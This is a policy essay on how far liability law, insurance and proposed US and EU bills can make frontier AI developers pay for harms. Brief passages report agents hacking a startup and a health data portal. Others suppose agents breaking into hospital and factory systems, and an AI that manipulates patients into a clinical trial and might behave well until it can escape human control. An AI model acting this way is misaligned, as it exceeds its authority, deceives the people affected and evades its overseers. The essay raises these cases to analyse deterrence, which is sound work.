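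The 1986 law left vaccine makers some economic motivation to ensure that their products are safe. Critics go too far when they claim that the law removed it, as the Heritage Foundation's *Restoring the Balance Between Children's Interests and Public Health* does. Injured people can still sue in some circumstances after going through the program, for example over a manufacturing defect, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. Makers could also lose customers, since most vaccines go to a few large buyers, such as the federal government and hospitals, and Kim and colleagues describe these buyers as putting quality first.

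Kim and colleagues also examined whether the law encouraged new vaccines. They followed 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995 and compared the four that gained protection from lawsuits with others that did not. Production of the protected vaccines rose, but on average companies did not start more clinical trials for them. Trials did increase after Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began to pay for certain vaccines. Clinical trials measure product development as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether companies worked more or less on safety. It does suggest that protection from lawsuits did more to keep existing vaccines on the market than to bring out improved ones.

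## How much a frontier AI developer could be made to pay

The largest AI developers have far more money than the oil drillers and gas stations that could leave others to clean up their pollution. At least one could probably pay in cash for a disaster as costly as Deepwater Horizon. But the AI accidents people fear most could do more harm than any company could pay for, and some would leave nobody able to sue.

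### Assets and market value

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed an S-1, the document that describes a company to US regulators and investors before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. In November, the company offered about 956 million of its own shares at $83 each, worth another $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together these amounts come to roughly $210 billion, about three times what the Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP.

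Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this to accounting, because when the company's shares rose in value, it had to revalue notes it had issued. Its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion.

Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Victims of an accident could not simply collect that sum, because it reflects the profits investors expect. The company could sell more shares to raise money, or victims could receive shares in a bankruptcy, but either way victims could get no more than the business was worth after the accident. If customers left or governments banned its main product, that might be a small fraction of $1.5 trillion.

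In a bankruptcy, victims would also compete with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Suppose the company has $210 billion left, owes victims $1 trillion, and owes suppliers $400 billion for broken contracts. If both groups rank equally, each receives 15 cents on the dollar, so the victims collect $150 billion.

Several other developers are very large or have wealthy owners. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Wieduwilt (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its initial public offering in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). In the same month, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI business.

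### Insurers' retreat from AI

Anthropic warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage." Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence, but insurers' behavior also supports it.

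Most businesses buy general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage they cause to others. Older policies often covered AI accidents because they did not mention AI, as the law firm Fenwick explains. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts insurers' standard policies, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damages, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

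*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. No "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer offered replacement coverage. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work.

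The exclusions vary, and some insurers have not used them. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to *The coverage gap*. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

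Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, another broker, said the industry could absorb one company's AI failure, but not a flaw in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims, according to the newsletter *P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence*. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $1 billion a year and rarely more than $1.3 billion. If the customers all rely on one model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing for all of them at once, the average is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays $100 billion about one year in 100 and nothing in the others.

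The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and could make them more or less careful. A large hospital without coverage has more to lose, and so more reason to choose its AI systems carefully. A small clinic may be unable to pay for an accident, and no insurer will be checking how it uses AI. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more concerned about adoption. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build a market for AI insurance.

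Ordinary insurance would add little to what victims could collect from the richest developers. The $500 million policy that covers a US nuclear site is about 0.2% of Anthropic's $210 billion. Insurance could still make such a developer safer, but only if the insurer could judge its precautions.

### Limits in contracts

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to *AI Insurance Problem*, a post on an investors' forum, though large customers may be able to negotiate other terms. Under this cap, if a company pays $2 million a year for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks largely on its own) and the agent destroys data worth $50 million, the developer owes at most $2 million, or 4% of the loss.

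The customer can at least offer to pay more for a higher limit. It also has a strong reason to supervise the agent, because it bears most of the loss.

The cap does not bind people who never agreed to the contract. If the same agent damages the computers of a hospital that has no dealings with the developer, the hospital can sue the developer for its whole loss, though it still has to prove its case under tort law. It could also sue the company that used the agent. If that company then tried to recover the money from the developer, the cap could apply to the company's claim.

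An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal losses, can instead increase what a developer pays. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in its filing. If the developer had given the company in the example such an indemnity, and it covered the hospital's claim, the developer would have to pay the full amount.

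Anthropic told investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It also noted that the law is unsettled on whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. The classification matters to injured people who have no contract with Anthropic, because strict liability for defects applies to products but usually not to services.

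### Lawsuits over smaller harms

Developers already pay for some of the harm they cause. In August 2025 Anthropic settled copyright claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover the full amount. In January 2026 a group of music publishers sued the company again, seeking more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That is about $150,000 per song, the most that US law allows for deliberate infringement. Copyright owners can choose damages from a range set by statute without proving how much money they lost.

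*P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence* cites a database with more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims were the largest categories, at 11.9% and 11.2%, followed by personal injury linked to privacy violations, at 10.2%.

Accidents involving agents could bring more cases. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's agents hacked an AI startup and breached an Australian health data portal. US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September 2026 that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct an agent. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

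The copyright settlement is good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit can make a developer pay a large sum. But the settlement was less than 1% of the money Anthropic now has, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after an accident large enough to bankrupt the company. Copyright owners also have an easier task than most accident victims, because they can identify the works that a company copied. If an AI agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim might first have to find out whose agent it was.

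### The share of expected harm that a developer bears

Under strict liability, and if every victim sues and wins, a developer bears this share of the expected harm from its systems:

E[min(H, A)] / E[H]

Here H is the harm in a year, A is the most that victims can collect from the developer, and E[ ] is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Suppose a developer's systems have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion accident, and a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion accident. With these invented probabilities, the expected harm is $10 million + $100 million + $1 billion, or $1.11 billion a year. The table shows how much of this the developer would expect to pay.

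| Most that victims can collect (A) | Expected payment for the $1bn accident | For the $100bn accident | For the $10tn accident | Total | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $1m | $0.1m | $0.01m | $1.11m | 0.1% |
| $1bn | $10m | $1m | $0.1m | $11.1m | 1% |
| $500bn | $10m | $100m | $50m | $160m | 14% |
| $1.5tn | $10m | $100m | $150m | $260m | 23% |
| No limit | $10m | $100m | $1bn | $1.11bn | 100% |

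A developer that can pay $500 billion bears 14% of the expected harm. If a damages cap limits its liability to $1 billion, it bears 1%. Even without a cap, a developer that can pay $1.5 trillion bears only 23%, because most of the expected harm comes from an accident that no developer could pay for in full.

As with a damages cap, a developer's limited assets weaken its incentive most for the largest accidents. A developer with $500 billion has the full incentive to prevent a $100 billion accident, but only a twentieth of the full incentive to prevent a $10 trillion accident.

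The result also depends heavily on the probability of the worst accident, which nobody knows. The developer with $500 billion would bear 55% of the expected harm if the $10 trillion accident were ten times less likely, and 6% if it were ten times more likely.

Under negligence, a developer that meets the legal standard owes nothing, so the same payments limit how much it will spend to comply. If these are the risks when it spends nothing on care, a careless developer with $500 billion expects to pay $160 million a year, so it will spend at most that much to meet the standard. With a $1 billion cap, it will spend at most $11.1 million a year.

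### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

Trout counts judgment-proofness among several distortions that can make companies less careful than they should be. Whether the largest AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. A company with $210 billion in cash could pay for a $50 billion accident, but even $1.5 trillion would cover only 15% of a $10 trillion one.

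A developer can also lose far more than its victims collect. If a disaster led governments to shut down a company worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders would lose almost everything, even if a cap kept damages at $1 billion. The cap would hardly affect the company's incentive to prevent that disaster, but it would matter more for an accident the business could survive. If the company lost few customers after an accident that did $100 billion of harm, a $1 billion cap would save it nearly $99 billion.

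However, the government might rescue a developer that it considered vital to the economy or national security. Trout calls the loss of caution that comes from expecting a bailout "charity hazard". Trout also sees a race for market share and overconfidence among founders as problems in frontier AI. A developer that is sure its system is safe will not spend much to avoid liability, however much money it has.

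Victims usually can't collect from a wealthy parent company if the developer is a separate subsidiary. Google and SpaceX would probably still bear some of the cost of an AI accident, since their own businesses depend on the same systems and reputation. But the increase in pollution by subsidiaries after the *Bestfoods* ruling suggests that corporate structure can affect safety.

Smaller developers are more clearly judgment-proof. In the table, a developer with $100 million bears about a thousandth of the expected harm. A small company is less likely to build the most capable models, but it could cause a large accident by modifying one. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so anyone can download, run and modify them. If someone removes the safeguards and causes harm, that person may have no money, and a court may decide the original developer isn't responsible. The developer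 also can't recall the copies once it discovers a flaw. Some open-weight developers are rich, but victims may struggle to collect from a company with no assets in their country.

Managers' shares give them a reason to protect the company, but not to consider harm beyond what the company can lose. Suppose a new system would add $5 billion to the value of a company worth $1 trillion, but has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion accident that would wipe the company out. A manager who owns 1% of the shares expects to gain about $50 million and lose about $10 million, so wants to release the system. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the company's gain.

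Managers may also care about safety for its own sake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share that carries no right to profits, so their control doesn't depend on how much of their own money is at risk. That control could help them resist pressure from investors to cut safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

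### Harm that no award can reach

A developer that caused human extinction would pay nothing, because there would be no victims to sue and no court to hear them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Suppose the developer in the table also has a 0.001% chance each year of causing extinction, and we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The expected harm rises from $1.11 billion to about $81 billion a year. The expected payment from a developer with $500 billion remains $160 million, so the share of expected harm it pays for falls from 14% to 0.2%. More assets or insurance would not increase its payment for extinction.

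The people who run AI companies would die too, and fear of death is a powerful reason to be careful, as it probably is for pilots. But while a pilot can avoid a crash by staying on the ground, a developer that holds back a dangerous system may still face the disaster if a rival releases a similar one, so its managers may see little safety in waiting.

Damages also depend on working courts. A war or a long collapse of the power grid could leave millions of people with good claims and no court to hear them. If someone used an AI system to seize control of a government, the new rulers could stop courts from hearing claims against themselves or the developer.

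In other cases the courts would work, but nobody could prove who was responsible. If someone used an AI model to help design a virus, investigators might never identify that person, let alone the model. Several models might have contributed, or the person might have succeeded without any of them. If victims could trace such harm to the developer only one time in four, its expected liability would fall by three quarters.

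Courts could make up for this with punitive damages after smaller accidents. But compensation for a $10 trillion accident would already take everything the developer had, so a larger award would not make it pay more.

Logs of what users asked and how the model responded would make harm easier to trace. A developer can keep these logs if it runs the model on its own servers, but anyone can run an open-weight model privately without creating them. The threat of liability may also discourage a developer from keeping logs, because they can help victims prove their case against it.

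## Laws and bills that limit or extend AI developers' liability

A developer's assets already limit what victims can collect after a very large accident. In 2026 some lawmakers proposed laws to lower that limit, while others proposed laws to make it easier for victims to win lawsuits. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect developers from the largest claims. The European Union, by contrast, has abolished a damages cap that could have covered AI products.

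### The Illinois shield for frontier developers

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or with computing that cost more than $100 million.

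The bill therefore doesn't shield developers from liability for every large accident. If a model recommended the wrong dose of a drug and thousands of doctors followed its advice, the shield probably wouldn't apply, because the doctors made the final decisions. It probably would apply if an agent broke into a hospital network on its own and patients died. The shield protects only developers, so victims could still sue the company that used the agent or the person who built the weapon, but these defendants may have far less money than the developer.

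Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A developer whose careless tests missed a danger would usually be negligent rather than reckless and so keep the shield, but it could lose the shield if it found the danger and released the model anyway. This gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, although a court might treat a deliberate refusal to look for dangers as reckless.

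The required documents are a modest check. The protocol need only give a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, risk thresholds and security, and the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer must have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so it could apparently stop its promised monitoring after release and still be protected. The developer can skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the new model will differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it has already evaluated.

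### How the shield differs from a cap

A developer whose model caused $20 billion of harm would pay $1 billion under a $1 billion cap and nothing under SB 3444. Yet under SB 3444 it could owe the full amount for an accident that caused $900 million of property damage and injured nobody.

For the very largest accidents this makes little difference to incentives, because a $1 billion cap already removes nearly all of the expected payment. The difference is much greater near the threshold. Suppose an accident would do $1.5 billion of property damage, and a system that quickly shuts the model down would reduce this to $800 million. If the developer is liable but not reckless, it pays the following amounts:

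| Rule | Payment without the shutdown system | Payment with it | Developer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1.5bn | $800m | $700m |
| $1bn cap | $1bn | $800m | $200m |
| SB 3444 | Nothing | $800m | −$800m |

Under SB 3444 the developer would be $800 million worse off for having limited the damage. It would lose the shield if it deliberately let an accident grow past the threshold, because that would be intentional or reckless. But the bill also weakens the incentive to build the shutdown system, a decision made before anyone knows how large an accident would be. Suppose the accident is equally likely to do $800 million or $1.5 billion of damage, and the system halves either figure. The system then cuts the average harm from $1.15 billion to $575 million, but raises the developer's average payment from $400 million to $575 million, because without it the developer would pay nothing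 for the larger accident.

The injury threshold could take effect at a much lower cost. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, a developer would owe $495 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. The developer would therefore have a reason to argue in court that its model had hurt at least 100 people, and the victims would have a reason to dispute it.

An Illinois law, like a damages cap in a single state, would have a small effect by itself because Illinois has less than 4% of the US population. It would matter more if other states or Congress copied it.

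### The argument for limiting liability

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports OpenAI's arguments for the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" that could create friction without meaningfully improving safety. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These are better arguments for uniform safety rules than for the liability shield, since states could adopt the same rules without limiting liability.

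A more general argument is that liability can keep useful products off the market, because a developer collects only part of the benefit its products create. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $3 billion, give everyone else $10 billion of benefits, and cause $5 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $8 billion from its release, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 billion and so would not release it. If a limit on damages reduced the developer's expected payment to $1 billion, it would release the model.

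The vaccine makers that left the market in the 1980s show that this is a real concern. But the evidence on innovation is mixed, since Galasso and Luo found fewer medical device patents in states with malpractice caps. A limit is a poor way to reward wider benefits, because it helps harmful models as much as beneficial ones. If the model in the example gave everyone else only $1 billion of benefits, its release would cost society $1 billion, but the limit would still make release profitable. A subsidy for beneficial uses could reward the developer without reducing what it pays for harm.

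The argument is even weaker under negligence, where a developer that takes reasonable care already owes nothing. Such a developer would mainly worry that a court might misjudge its conduct. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define how careful AI companies have to be or who pays for damage by rogue agents. Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty by setting a clearer standard, without excusing developers that fail to meet it.

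Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from liability as a "carrot" that governments could offer developers in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Regulators need evidence that only the developers hold, and a company that doesn't fear lawsuits has less reason to hide bad test results.

SB 3444 would get very little from developers in return for limiting their liability. It requires only summaries, lets developers redact trade secrets, and has them state whether they use outside assessors without requiring them to do so. Illinois has since required more through SB 315, its law on safety frameworks for large frontier developers. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and undergo third-party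 audits from 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Opposition to the shield

Critics of SB 3444 objected mainly to its fault rule. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter in cases about highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Weil called the documents "a very weak requirement" for near-total protection. Munis (2026) reports both views in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*.

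Developers would remain liable under the bill for reckless conduct and for smaller accidents, so Anthropic overstated the bill's reach when it opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic had reason to criticize OpenAI, its competitor, but the liability shield would have protected Anthropic too, so money alone doesn't easily explain its opposition.

The bill has little chance of becoming law in its original form. Cunningham wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reports. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as in committee. Unless both chambers pass it, it will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

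### Safety duties in a rival Illinois bill

Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, an Illinois bill titled the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would require frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to follow a published safety plan. It would also bar them from releasing a model, or using it internally, if doing so posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. As in SB 3444, only certain kinds of incidents count, such as a cyberattack without human oversight.

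A developer would owe these duties whether or not anyone had been hurt, whereas under SB 3444 a developer needs the documents only to qualify for immunity. The duties can therefore address disasters that would leave nobody able to sue. They don't fix or cap what victims receive, so ordinary tort law would still determine who pays after an accident. Courts often treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, unless the law prevents this.

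Munis reports that SB 3261 would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. However, the bill's definitions and safety duties require chatbot companies to plan for and report these harms, not to compensate families for them.

SB 315, which Illinois did adopt, also leaves compensation to ordinary tort law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, as MultiState notes, so victims cannot sue a developer simply for violating it.

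### Reasonable care in Vermont

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026), a bill on generative and high-impact AI systems, would make a developer liable "only if" the victim proves that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the system's design, its warnings or an explicit promise about its safety. The bill covers financial and emotional harm as well as physical injury, and it doesn't cap damages, so a careless developer would owe the full loss however large the accident was.

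Vermont's bill gives developers a much stronger incentive to take care than SB 3444 does. Suppose reasonable care costs $6 million, while avoiding recklessness costs $1 million. For a critical harm, SB 3444 gives a developer no liability-based reason to spend more than $1 million. Vermont's bill gives it a reason to spend the full $6 million if its expected payment for being careless exceeds the extra cost.

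To show that a design was defective, the victim must point to a feasible alternative that would have reduced the risk without making the product much less useful. This can be a different way of training, testing or releasing the system. A victim might argue that a developer should have kept a model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights. Allowing victims to challenge how a system was released partly corrects a weakness of negligence, which usually has little influence on whether a company releases a risky product at all.

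The bill also has a safe harbor. Courts would presume that a product was not defective if the developer had tested and audited it, disclosed foreseeable risks and reduced them as far as possible, among other steps. Victims could still win by rebutting that presumption, whereas under SB 3444 they would have to show intent or recklessness. But the safe harbor relies heavily on "industry best practices," so developers could end up largely setting their own standard, as doctors do when courts judge them by medical custom.

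One clause seems to be a drafting mistake. Read literally, it requires a victim to prove that the developer *did* account for foreseeable uses of its system, which would help the developer's defense.

The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would also allow claims over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a similar federal proposal, would let individuals and groups of victims sue in federal court.

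### The end of Europe's optional cap

Under European Union law, a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries that its defective products cause. The 1985 Product Liability Directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. The cap could be no lower than €70 million, and Germany, Spain and Portugal adopted one. The EU's revised directive, adopted in 2024, removes this option for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

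Germany's Product Liability Act capped a manufacturer's liability for a single defect at €85 million. If one defect did €850 million of harm to 1,000 people, each could collect only a tenth of their loss under the act. They could also sue for negligence, where the cap did not apply and German courts often require the manufacturer to show it wasn't at fault. The cap therefore probably weakened safety incentives less than its size suggests, and removing it will strengthen them less too.

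Germany's draft act, which the federal cabinet approved in December 2025, drops the cap, and the directive doesn't allow any member state to keep one. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so a national cap might still apply to an AI model released in 2025, unless later changes were substantial enough to make it a new product.

Germany also caps damages outside product liability. Its Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for accidents, but caps total damages for deaths and injuries at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused it. The cap protects the keeper, not the company that developed the driving system.

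The revised directive counts software, including AI, as a product. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) predicts that it will make claims over defective AI software easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules should help people harmed by opaque AI systems.

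The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive sets no cap on damages, but it leaves out many kinds of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. Suppose a defective AI agent causes €2 billion of harm, of which €100 million is injuries to people and the rest is lost business. The directive would cover at most €100 million, or 5% of the harm. A developer also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defense. The defense could matter for frontier models because their abilities sometimes surprise their developers.

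A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims who sue under national negligence rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's carelessness had caused what its system did. The directive would not have set or capped damages. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Whether to revive the proposal was again in dispute in October 2026. A revival would matter most to businesses, since the revised product rules don't cover their losses.

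### The CLAIM Act and the bill on hacking agents

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If the government relies on lawsuits instead of rules, gaps in liability law do more harm. For example, the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting alone. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

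In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. That would help people who have no contract with the developer and so have the least power to demand precautions. News reports on the draft describe who could sue and under what rule, but do not mention any limit on damages.

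A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc says a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on a model's ability to hack, which is closer to negligence than to Trahan's rule.

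If an AI agent acting on its own does something that would be a crime for a human, Trahan's draft would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. SB 3444 would excuse a careless developer for the same act if the harm was large enough.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills in July for state legislators to adapt. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence.

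The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't cap damages, but it limits the separate civil penalties that a state attorney general can seek to $5 million per violation, except for infrastructure disruption.

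Like SB 3444, this bill has a threshold, but it works in the opposite direction. Suppose a developer has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing under negligence. It would pay nothing if its model caused $900 million of property damage, but it would pay the full amount if the damage were $1.1 billion. Preventing the last $200 million of harm would therefore save it $1.1 billion. That incentive is too strong at that point, but it does encourage safety. The bill also counts deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months, so a popular chatbot that contributed to 100 separate deaths in a year could meet the threshold.

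Liability would be joint and several among the developers who helped build the model. If a small company modified a large developer's open-weight model and the result caused a catastrophe, victims could collect full damages from the large developer. For open-weight models, this liability would cover reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. The rule would give the original developer a strong reason to consider what others might do with the weights, but it could also discourage releases that would do more good than harm.

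The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* sets no minimum level of harm. It would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, and let courts apply the state's existing rules on defects. It adds no cap, but any existing state caps on product liability damages would presumably still apply. Developers, distributors and the businesses that use a model could be jointly liable.

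Developers would also have to keep logs and test results for at least six years. A court could assume that any records they failed to produce would have counted against them. These rules address the worry that liability discourages companies from keeping evidence.

Both model bills would override contract terms that limit liability for claims under the bills, and would void any promise by another company to cover the developer's liability.

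### One accident under each rule

The proposals and the revised EU directive differ in who pays, for which losses and under what rule:

| Text | Who pays | For what | Limit on damages | Fault rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | Frontier developers | Critical harms | Nothing owed if the conditions are met; otherwise no cap | Intent or recklessness |
| Illinois SB 3261 (bill) | Left to tort law | Left to tort law | None in its safety duties | Left to tort law |
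| Vermont H.792 (bill) | Developers, and some businesses that alter or misuse a system | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | None | Failure to take reasonable care |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive (applies from December 9, 2026) | Manufacturers, including software developers | Injury and loss of private property or data | None; old option abolished | Strict liability for defects |
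| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever is at fault | Losses that national law covers | None of its own | Fault, with some presumptions for victims |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (model bill) | Frontier developers, jointly | Catastrophic harm | None | Strict liability |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | Developers, distributors and business users, jointly | Harm from defective models | None of its own | The state's rules on defects |
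| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | Developers | Harm by their agents | None reported | Liability despite reasonable care |

Suppose an AI agent breaks into factories' control systems without any human telling it to, and destroys $2 billion of equipment. The developer published the required documents and was careless but not reckless. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing. Under Vermont's bill or the institute's catastrophic harm bill, it would owe the full $2 billion. The revised EU directive wouldn't apply, because the equipment belongs to businesses. If the developer had taken reasonable care, it would owe nothing under Vermont's bill but would still be liable under the institute's bill and Trahan's draft.

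None of these texts requires a developer to hold assets or insurance. A developer with $100 million could therefore pay at most 5% of the loss, even under strict liability with no cap.

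## Proposals for AI harms larger than the developer can pay

Stricter liability can't make a developer pay money it doesn't have, and a developer would pay no damages for a disaster that left nobody to sue. Scholars have proposed four ways to give developers a reason to prevent such disasters: larger awards after smaller accidents, shared liability among developers, compulsory insurance, and a government guarantee. All four work well only if someone can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

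### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, the law professor who would apply strict liability to frontier development, would also use punitive damages when an accident reveals that a system could have done far more harm. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky to learn about the problem this way, because a more capable system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil would make the developer pay for both the patients' injuries and the larger risk it took.

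Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S in a particular case:

S = N × (c / C) × (e / E)

N is the expected harm from disasters for which no court could make the developer pay. It is what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system. The harm to the victims in this case is c, and C is the total harm the developer could expect to have to compensate.

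The last two terms, e and E, measure how closely an injury is connected with the disaster. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, e is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, e is 0.2. E is the average of e over all injuries the system might cause.

Suppose the system in the example has a 10% chance of deceiving patients and a separate 10% chance of mixing up their records. Either accident would do $50 million of harm, so C is $10 million. The system also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. With each life valued at $1 million, as before, N is $8 billion. Precautions against deception reduce the risk of extinction in the same proportion (e = 1), while precautions against mix-ups don't reduce it at all (e = 0), so E is 0.5. If the system deceives patients, the punitive damages are

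$8 billion × (50 / 10) × (1 / 0.5) = $80 billion

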